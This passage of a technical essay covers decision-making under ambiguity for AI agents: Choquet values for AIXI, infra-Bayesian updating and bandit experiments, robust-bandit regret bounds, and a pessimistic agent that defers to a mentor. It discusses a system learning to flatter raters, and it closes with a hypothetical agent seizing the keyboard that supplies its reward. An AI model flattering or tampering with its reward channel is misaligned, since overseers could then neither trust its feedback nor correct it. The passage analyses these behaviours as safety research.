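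It also has to discard distributions that fit the data badly. *Bayesian learning with multiple priors and non-vanishing ambiguity* describes an agent that updates only the priors that pass a plausibility test. One simple test keeps every split of the undecided raters that makes the answers at least a tenth as likely as the best-fitting split does. If the answers divide evenly, the results are as follows:

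| Raters tested | Share of undecided raters who reward accuracy | Value of f | Value of g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 100% | 1 | 3.67 |
| 10 | 20 to 80% | 2.18 | 3.67 |
| 100 | 39 to 61% | 3.36 | 3.67 |
| 1,000 | 47 to 53% | 3.80 | 3.67 |

The system switches from g to f after about 370 answers. A stricter test would make it switch sooner. The strictest, the maximum-likelihood rule, would keep only the best-fitting split, however few answers the system had.

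*Bayesian learning with multiple priors and non-vanishing ambiguity* reports that in two earlier models, by Marinacci and by Epstein and Schneider, ambiguity vanishes and the agent learns the truth when all the evidence comes from one urn. For a system learning from raters, the corresponding condition is that every tested rater comes from the same pool the judge will come from. If each rater comes from a different pool and nobody knows how the pools are related, each new rater brings new ambiguity, and even the thousandth answer gives the system little information about the next rater.

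More answers also don't help if every candidate predicts them equally well, as happens when the logs don't show which answer came first. Before asking, a system can check whether the candidates' predictions differ for the probable answers, and if they don't, the developer needs a different question.

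## What has been proved or built for agents with incomplete hypotheses?

The update rules discussed so far assume that the credal set contains the truth. If it doesn't, more feedback can make a system steadily more confident of something false. Researchers have designed several agents whose hypotheses are missing or incomplete, but most of this work concerns what the agent will observe and treats its goals as given.

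### Predictors that fall silent

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is a mathematical ideal of a learning agent. It considers every environment that a program could simulate, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. Its predictions are based on Ray Solomonoff's 1964 method, which averages the forecasts of all programs that predict a sequence symbol by symbol.

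Some of these programs stop producing output, for example by entering an endless loop after the tenth symbol. No algorithm can identify all such programs in advance, so the average has to include them, and the probability they contributed is lost when they stop. Let ν(x) be the probability that a sequence of 0s and 1s begins with the string x. Under an ordinary probability, ν(x) equals ν(x0) + ν(x1), because one of the two symbols must come next. Under a semimeasure, ν(x) can also be larger than that sum. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives a simple example that assigns probability 1/4 to sequences beginning with 0 and 1/4 to those beginning with 1, leaving the other half unassigned.

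The missing probability is usually interpreted as the chance that the interaction ends there, which for an agent means death. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match the chance of death. They suggest that the sequence may continue but that the predictor has no information about how. The probability missing at x then belongs to the set of all continuations of x, without being divided among them.

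On this second interpretation, ν is a belief function and therefore supermodular, like the cautious capacity in the running example. The agent calculates the Choquet value under ν by averaging utilities as usual, but assigns the probability missing at x to the worst continuation of x.

### What is the missing probability worth?

Wyeth and Hutter illustrate the difference with a "perilous" environment. At each step the agent chooses action 1, for a reward of 1, or action 2, for a reward of 2. Each time it chooses action 2, half of the remaining probability is lost before the reward arrives. The reward at step t has weight 2^(−t), so the safe policy, which always chooses action 1, has a total value of 1.

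The risky policy always chooses action 2. The probability that the predictions last until step t is 2^(−t), so under the death interpretation the policy is worth

the sum over t of 2^(−t) × 2 × 2^(−t) = 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3.

Under the ignorance interpretation, rewards continue after the predictions stop. The lowest possible reward in this environment is 1, so the Choquet integral adds 1 at each step t for the missing probability of 1 − 2^(−t). This contributes

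the sum over t of 2^(−t) × (1 − 2^(−t)) = 1 − 1/3 = 2/3,

which brings the total to 4/3. A third approach, due to Solomonoff, drops the programs that have stopped and rescales the remaining predictions to add up to 1. The risky policy then earns 2 at every step.

| Treatment of the missing probability | Risky policy | Safe policy |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 2/3 | 1 |
| Ignorance, valued by the Choquet integral | 4/3 | 1 |
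| Rescaling | 2 | 1 |

The agent avoids the risky policy only if it treats missing predictions as death. The Choquet rule is also pessimistic, but its worst case depends on which rewards are possible. If the lowest possible reward were c instead of 1, the risky policy would be worth 2/3 + 2c/3, and the agent would choose it whenever c was above one half. At c = 0 the Choquet value equals the value under the death interpretation. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two values are equal whenever rewards are never negative and 0 is a possible reward, because the worst continuation then gives zero reward, as death does.

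The Choquet rule has the advantage that adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change its choice. Subtracting 1 from both rewards lowers both Choquet values by 1, so the risky policy stays ahead. Under the death interpretation, the same change leaves the risky policy worth 1/3 and the safe one worth 0, which reverses the choice, because the value of being dead stays at 0 while everything else falls. If an agent's rewards are all negative, death becomes attractive, as earlier work by Martin, Everitt and Hutter found. The Choquet rule's advantage doesn't extend to cases where different constants are added to different candidate rewards, which is the problem that preference comparisons create.

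Wyeth and Hutter also prove that the Choquet value is lower semicomputable, meaning that a program can produce a rising series of lower bounds that converges on it, though there may be no way to tell how close a given bound is. The proof assumes that the utility function is continuous and never negative, and that programs can approximate both it and the semimeasure from below. The Choquet value treats missing probability as if it led to the worst outcome, so the value can only rise as the predictors run for longer and supply more of that probability. Under the death interpretation with negative rewards, new predictions can also lower the value, so the result fails in general. The practical gain is small, because existing methods for approximating AIXI need only a weaker property.

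The Choquet value is also an ordinary expected utility over histories that may stop, where each stopped history is given the utility of its worst continuation. A policy that is best at the start therefore remains best as the history unfolds, except with probability zero, so the reversals described in the previous section do not occur.

Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that treating the missing probability as ignorance does not by itself justify pessimism, and that a principled way of rescaling might be better. Their theory also does not represent uncertainty about the reward, because the missing probability concerns only what the agent will see. They replace AIXI's reward with any continuous utility function, partly so that a user could specify one, but the agent knows that function exactly.

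### Hypotheses that describe part of the world

Solomonoff's method can consider every program because it is a theoretical ideal that does not have to be run. A real agent has to work with fewer hypotheses. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, explains why the true hypothesis will usually not be among them. The agent cannot simulate anything more complex than itself, but the world contains the agent and other agents that may be modelling it.

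A wrong list of hypotheses is sometimes harmless. Suppose an agent assumes that a coin has some fixed bias and estimates the chance of heads by Laplace's rule, (heads so far + 1)/(tosses so far + 2). If heads and tails in fact alternate, the estimate settles at one half, which is a reasonable summary. If the coin instead gives one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, the estimate keeps failing. After the four heads, the agent has seen five heads in seven tosses, so it puts the chance of heads at 2/3, and eight tails follow. At the end of every later run, it again gives about 2/3 to the outcome that is about to stop, and each mistake lasts twice as long as the one before.

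Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020 to deal with this problem. In their theory, a hypothesis is a credal set rather than a single distribution, so it can describe some features of the world and leave others open. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities can fairly accurately describe the robot's movements and the objects it handles, but describing the people around it requires a set of distributions. The agent's hypotheses then need to include only a correct partial description of the world, not a complete one. The introductory series *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* describes how an agent can use such partial descriptions to merge detailed situations into coarser ones and still have a performance guarantee.

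Gelb illustrates the benefit with a bet. There are two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. A predictor called Omega picks one of them, and a player may bet on the answer, winning 1.1 if right and losing 1 if wrong. A Bayesian player who assumes that Omega's choice is unrelated to the player's answers expects to gain 0.05 and accepts. But the player has only a 1/4 chance of being right about both questions, and Omega can pick one that the player has wrong whenever there is one. The player therefore loses an average of 0.475 per round (1/4 × 1.1 − 3/4 × 1 = −0.475). An infra-Bayesian player considers every possible rule by which Omega might choose, finds that every bet has a negative expected value in the worst case, and declines. The Bayesian player could also avoid this loss by allowing for a link between Omega's choice and the player's answers, but would have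 to think of that link first.

One reader objected that an agent can identify a hypothesis without being able to simulate it. Suppose an unknown function takes a network and returns either the size of its largest group of points that are all connected to each other or the size of its largest group in which no two points are connected. Both are hard to compute in general, but a single query about a fully connected network shows which function it is. One reply was that such cases are contrived, and that nobody could write down a learnable list of hypotheses that included an exact description of the universe. That seems right for the physical world but is less clear for candidate rewards, since a rater's preferences could be much simpler than the world the rater lives in.

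### Carrying forward what can no longer happen

The infra-Bayesian update differs from full Bayesian updating in what it does with the branches that an observation rules out. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, describe a version for finite problems. Each member of the agent's set is a pair (m, b), where m gives weights to possible histories and b is a number called the offset. The value of an option under the pair is

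(its payoffs, each multiplied by its weight in m, added up) + b.

The agent judges the option by the lowest such value in the set. Before any observation, m is a probability distribution and b is 0. When the agent learns that event E happened, it removes all histories outside E from m and adds the payoff they would have contributed to b. It then shifts and rescales all the pairs together so that a constant payoff of 0 is worth 0 and a constant payoff of 1 is worth 1.

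In the running example, a share p of the pool rewards accuracy, and the chosen rater says they do not reward agreement (θ3). Each member of the set now has a weight of 1/3 on brevity (θ1) and p on accuracy (θ2). Suppose the system chooses between bets on "θ1 or θ3" and "θ2 or θ3". Both bets would have paid 1 under θ3, so the offset is the lost probability of θ3, which is 2/3 − p.

| Bet | Value under one member of the set | Lowest value |
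|---|---|---|
| "θ1 or θ3" | 1/3 + (2/3 − p) = 1 − p | 1/3 |
| "θ2 or θ3" | p + (2/3 − p) = 2/3 | 2/3 |

These are the values the bets had before the answer, so the system carries out its plan. If it is instead choosing between plain bets on θ1 and θ2, neither would have paid anything under θ3, so the offset is 0. The bets are then worth 1/3 and 0 before rescaling, and the system again keeps its original preference. In either case, it would not give up any reward to avoid hearing the answer.

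Siniscalchi's objection to Hanany and Klibanoff's rules applies here too, since the system's preference after a "no" still depends on what it would have won after a "yes". But the infra-Bayesian version is easier to inspect. The plan affects the offset but not the proportions of the weights in m, so a developer could look at m alone to see what the system had learned about the rater.

### A first implementation

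Aryal and colleagues built an agent of this kind for problems in which only what the agent has learned carries over from one choice to the next. Most were bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among "arms", each with its own unknown chance of paying out, like the levers of slot machines. The program stores only the set's corner points, which is enough because the update never creates new ones. With a single pair and ordinary probabilities, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent in four test environments.

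In another test, the first arm's chance of paying out lay between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second's between 0.4 and 0.8, and both could change at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees an average of 0.4. It had lower worst-case regret than Bayesian agents that were certain of one corner of the range. This is weak evidence for the theory because, as Aryal and colleagues concede, a Bayesian agent that spread its belief evenly over the range would also have chosen the second arm.

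They also tested the agent on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $10 in an opaque box only if it predicts that the agent will leave a visible $1 behind. If the predictor's accuracy is α, taking only the opaque box earns 10α dollars on average, and taking both earns 11 − 10α. The agent correctly took only the opaque box when α was above 0.55 and both when it was below. It already knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn.

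The most informative test used two arms that paid out with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7. In "risky" worlds, pulling the arm that paid out more often could also lose the agent 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign probabilities to the world being "safe" or "risky", while each Bayesian agent started with a probability for each. The table shows the results for agents that always took the option they rated highest, with regret totalled over a whole run.

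| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 0.650 | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.000 | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoided the disaster that a badly wrong prior caused, but it did no better than a Bayesian agent with the right prior. Where nearly all worlds were safe, it gave up almost all the available gain. The arms differ by 0.4 per pull in a safe world, so a regret of 39.6 equals the loss from 99 pulls of the worse arm. Both kinds of agent had safe and risky worlds among their hypotheses, so the experiment tests the effect of a bad prior. It does not test the effect of a missing hypothesis, the problem that originally motivated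 the theory.

The program handles only small, finite problems, and its regret still grows in proportion to the number of choices. The agent is uncertain about its environment. It doesn't know the arms' payouts in advance, but it sees each payout and knows that more is better.

### Learning against an adversary

Work on robust bandits asks how fast an agent can learn which partial description is correct. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, set up the problem as a game of T rounds. Each hypothesis h assigns a credal set h(x) of outcome distributions to every arm x. An adversary secretly picks the true hypothesis h* at the start. In each round:

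1. The learner picks an arm x.
2. The adversary picks any distribution in h*(x).
3. The learner sees an outcome y drawn from that distribution.
4. The learner receives the reward r(x, y).

The guaranteed value V* is the highest expected reward that a single arm guarantees under every distribution h* allows. The learner's regret is T × V* minus its expected total reward. This is a weaker standard than the minimax regret discussed earlier, which compares a policy with the best alternative under the same distribution. In the test with ranges of 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.4 to 0.8, V* is 0.4, so a learner that averages 0.4 has no regret even if the other arm's expected reward was 0.7 throughout.

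Appel and Kosoy chose this standard because the usual one, which compares the learner with the best behaviour in hindsight, can be unattainable. When episodes have many steps, regret measured that way can grow exponentially with their length. A learner that meets the weaker standard can still benefit from a favourable environment, because if several partial descriptions are correct, its average reward approaches or exceeds the highest of their guaranteed values. They proved regret bounds for a broad class of problems, including ones with many steps per episode, but did not look for algorithms that run in a reasonable time.

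Kosoy and Pathak found such an algorithm for one class. Arms and outcomes are points in two balls, the reward is a linear function of both, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that link the arm to the mean outcome. The adversary may choose any distribution whose mean satisfies the equations. The learner doesn't know the equations, but it keeps a record of the arms it has played and the average outcomes that followed. From this record it calculates a penalty p(x, y), which is large when outcome y after arm x is unlike anything it has seen. It then picks the arm with the highest score

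U(x) = the minimum, over all outcomes y, of [r(x, y) + λ × p(x, y)].

The learner plays that arm until n × p(x, average outcome) reaches 1, where n is the number of rounds since it chose the arm. It then adds the average to its record and chooses again. The record grows quickly enough that the learner chooses an arm only about log T times. Each choice adds about λ to the regret and each round adds about 1/λ, so the total is roughly λ log T + T/λ. Setting λ to √T makes this about √T, up to logarithmic factors, and no learner can improve on √T by more than such factors. The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks towards zero, falling to about a tenth when the number of rounds grows a hundredfold. Kosoy and Pathak first reached T^(2/3) and credit the AI model GPT-6 Astra with the improvement to √T.

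The minimum in the score makes the learner pessimistic about outcomes that experience has shown to be possible, but the penalty gives little weight to unfamiliar bad outcomes. The learner therefore tries arms it knows nothing about, which a purely pessimistic system would avoid.

Small changes to the problem can make the calculation NP-hard. This happens if the outcomes form a simplex, the natural shape when the mean outcome is a list of probabilities, or if the arms form a cube. A fast learner for either case would also provide a fast way to solve a huge family of problems that experts believe have no fast solution. For the cube, Kosoy and Pathak use a network, and each arm assigns every point i in it a coordinate xᵢ between −1 and 1. They construct a hypothesis under which an arm's guaranteed value rises with the sum of (xᵢ − xⱼ)² over all connected pairs. The sum is highest when every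 coordinate is −1 or 1, and each connection between a point at −1 and a point at 1 then adds 4. Finding the best arm therefore means splitting the points into two groups with as many connections between them as possible, which is a well-known NP-hard problem. The difficulty arises even if the learner already knows the true hypothesis. In another of their examples, finding the best arm is easy once the hypothesis is known, but learning is still hard.

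### Can an unknown reward be an unknown outcome?

In all of these results the learner knows the function r. Kosoy and Pathak move an unknown reward into the outcome to show that their problem includes an older one, the stochastic linear bandit, in which each arm's mean reward is an unknown linear function of the arm. They let the outcome y be the reward itself and set r(x, y) = y, so r is known and the uncertainty is in the hypotheses about y.

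This works because the learner sees y after every round. A system with several candidate rewards sees something else, such as which of two answers a rater picked. If the true reward were part of the outcome, the protocol would show it to the system, leaving no problem to solve. If it isn't, the system can't calculate r(x, y) from what it sees.

In the running example, the feedback may never force a choice between accuracy and agreement, so that it looks the same whether the undecided raters all want accuracy or all want agreement. If so, the learner's minimax regret stays at 3 points per round, however long it learns. An even mixture of the blunt policy f and the flattering policy h achieves this regret.

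A designer could instead treat the whole range of possible divisions as one partial hypothesis. A system that always plays the even mixture then has no regret by the weaker standard of robust bandits. But a maxmin system would choose that mixture without any feedback, so the learning theory adds nothing.

Another option is to define the reward as the rater's visible approval. The system then observes its reward every time, so the results on robust bandits apply if the problem has the right form. But this assumes that people want whatever raters visibly approve of. If raters approve of flattery that misleads them, a system with low regret will learn to flatter. Kosoy and Pathak mention partial monitoring, an existing theory in which the learner's signal need not reveal its reward. It fits the problem of candidate rewards more closely, but it measures regret against the best action rather than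 a guaranteed value.

### A pessimist with a mentor

An earlier construction deals more directly with uncertainty about the reward. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that starts with a long list of possible world-models, each of which predicts both observations and rewards, and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. At each step, the agent selects models in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. A higher β includes more models and makes the agent more cautious.

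Pessimism discourages exploration, so the agent can hand a decision to a mentor, such as a human. To decide when, it draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random according to their current probabilities and calculates the reward the mentor would get in that world. It defers if this reward exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that value is 0.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's expected reward eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 1/2, the agent ends up choosing the better action more than half the time.

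Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. For any event in a broad class, the probability that the agent never brings it about for the first time by its own action is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c × w),

where w is the prior probability of the true world-model and c × w is the prior probability of its "twin". The twin makes the same predictions as the true model until the event happens, and predicts a reward of 0 forever afterwards. Until the event happens, no observation can count against the twin without counting equally against the truth. If β is high enough, the twin therefore stays among the models that the agent considers. Causing the event then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor. The designer does not have to describe the event or even think of it. But β may have to be extremely high. If w is 1 per cent and c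 is 1/10, keeping the chance of failure below 5 per cent requires β to be above 99.995 per cent.

The theorems assume that the true world-model and the true model of the mentor are both on the agent's lists. A list of all computable models makes this assumption mild, but nobody could run the resulting agent. The theorems also assume that the rewards the agent receives stay above some positive number. This makes the value of 0 in the twin model a known lower bound, but candidate rewards learned from comparisons have no such bound.

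In an informal appendix, Cohen and Hutter apply the idea to uncertainty about the reward itself. Suppose people enter the agent's reward at a keyboard. One world-model predicts that the reward is whatever number someone enters, and another predicts that it is how satisfied the people are. Both fit the evidence equally well as long as the people enter their honest opinion. Let seizing the keyboard be worth 1 under the first model and 0.1 under the second, and let honest work be worth 0.8 under both. If the first model has probability 0.9 and the second 0.1, a Bayesian agent values seizing the keyboard at 0.91 and does it. A pessimistic agent with β at 0.95 has to consider both models, so it values seizing the keyboard at 0.1 and keeps working.

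With β at 0.85, the first model alone would cover the required share of belief, and the pessimistic agent would seize the keyboard too. Honest work produces no evidence that could raise the second model's probability, so the agent's good behaviour depends on its prior and on β. Cohen and Hutter offer the argument as a motivation for pessimism and do not claim it settles the matter.
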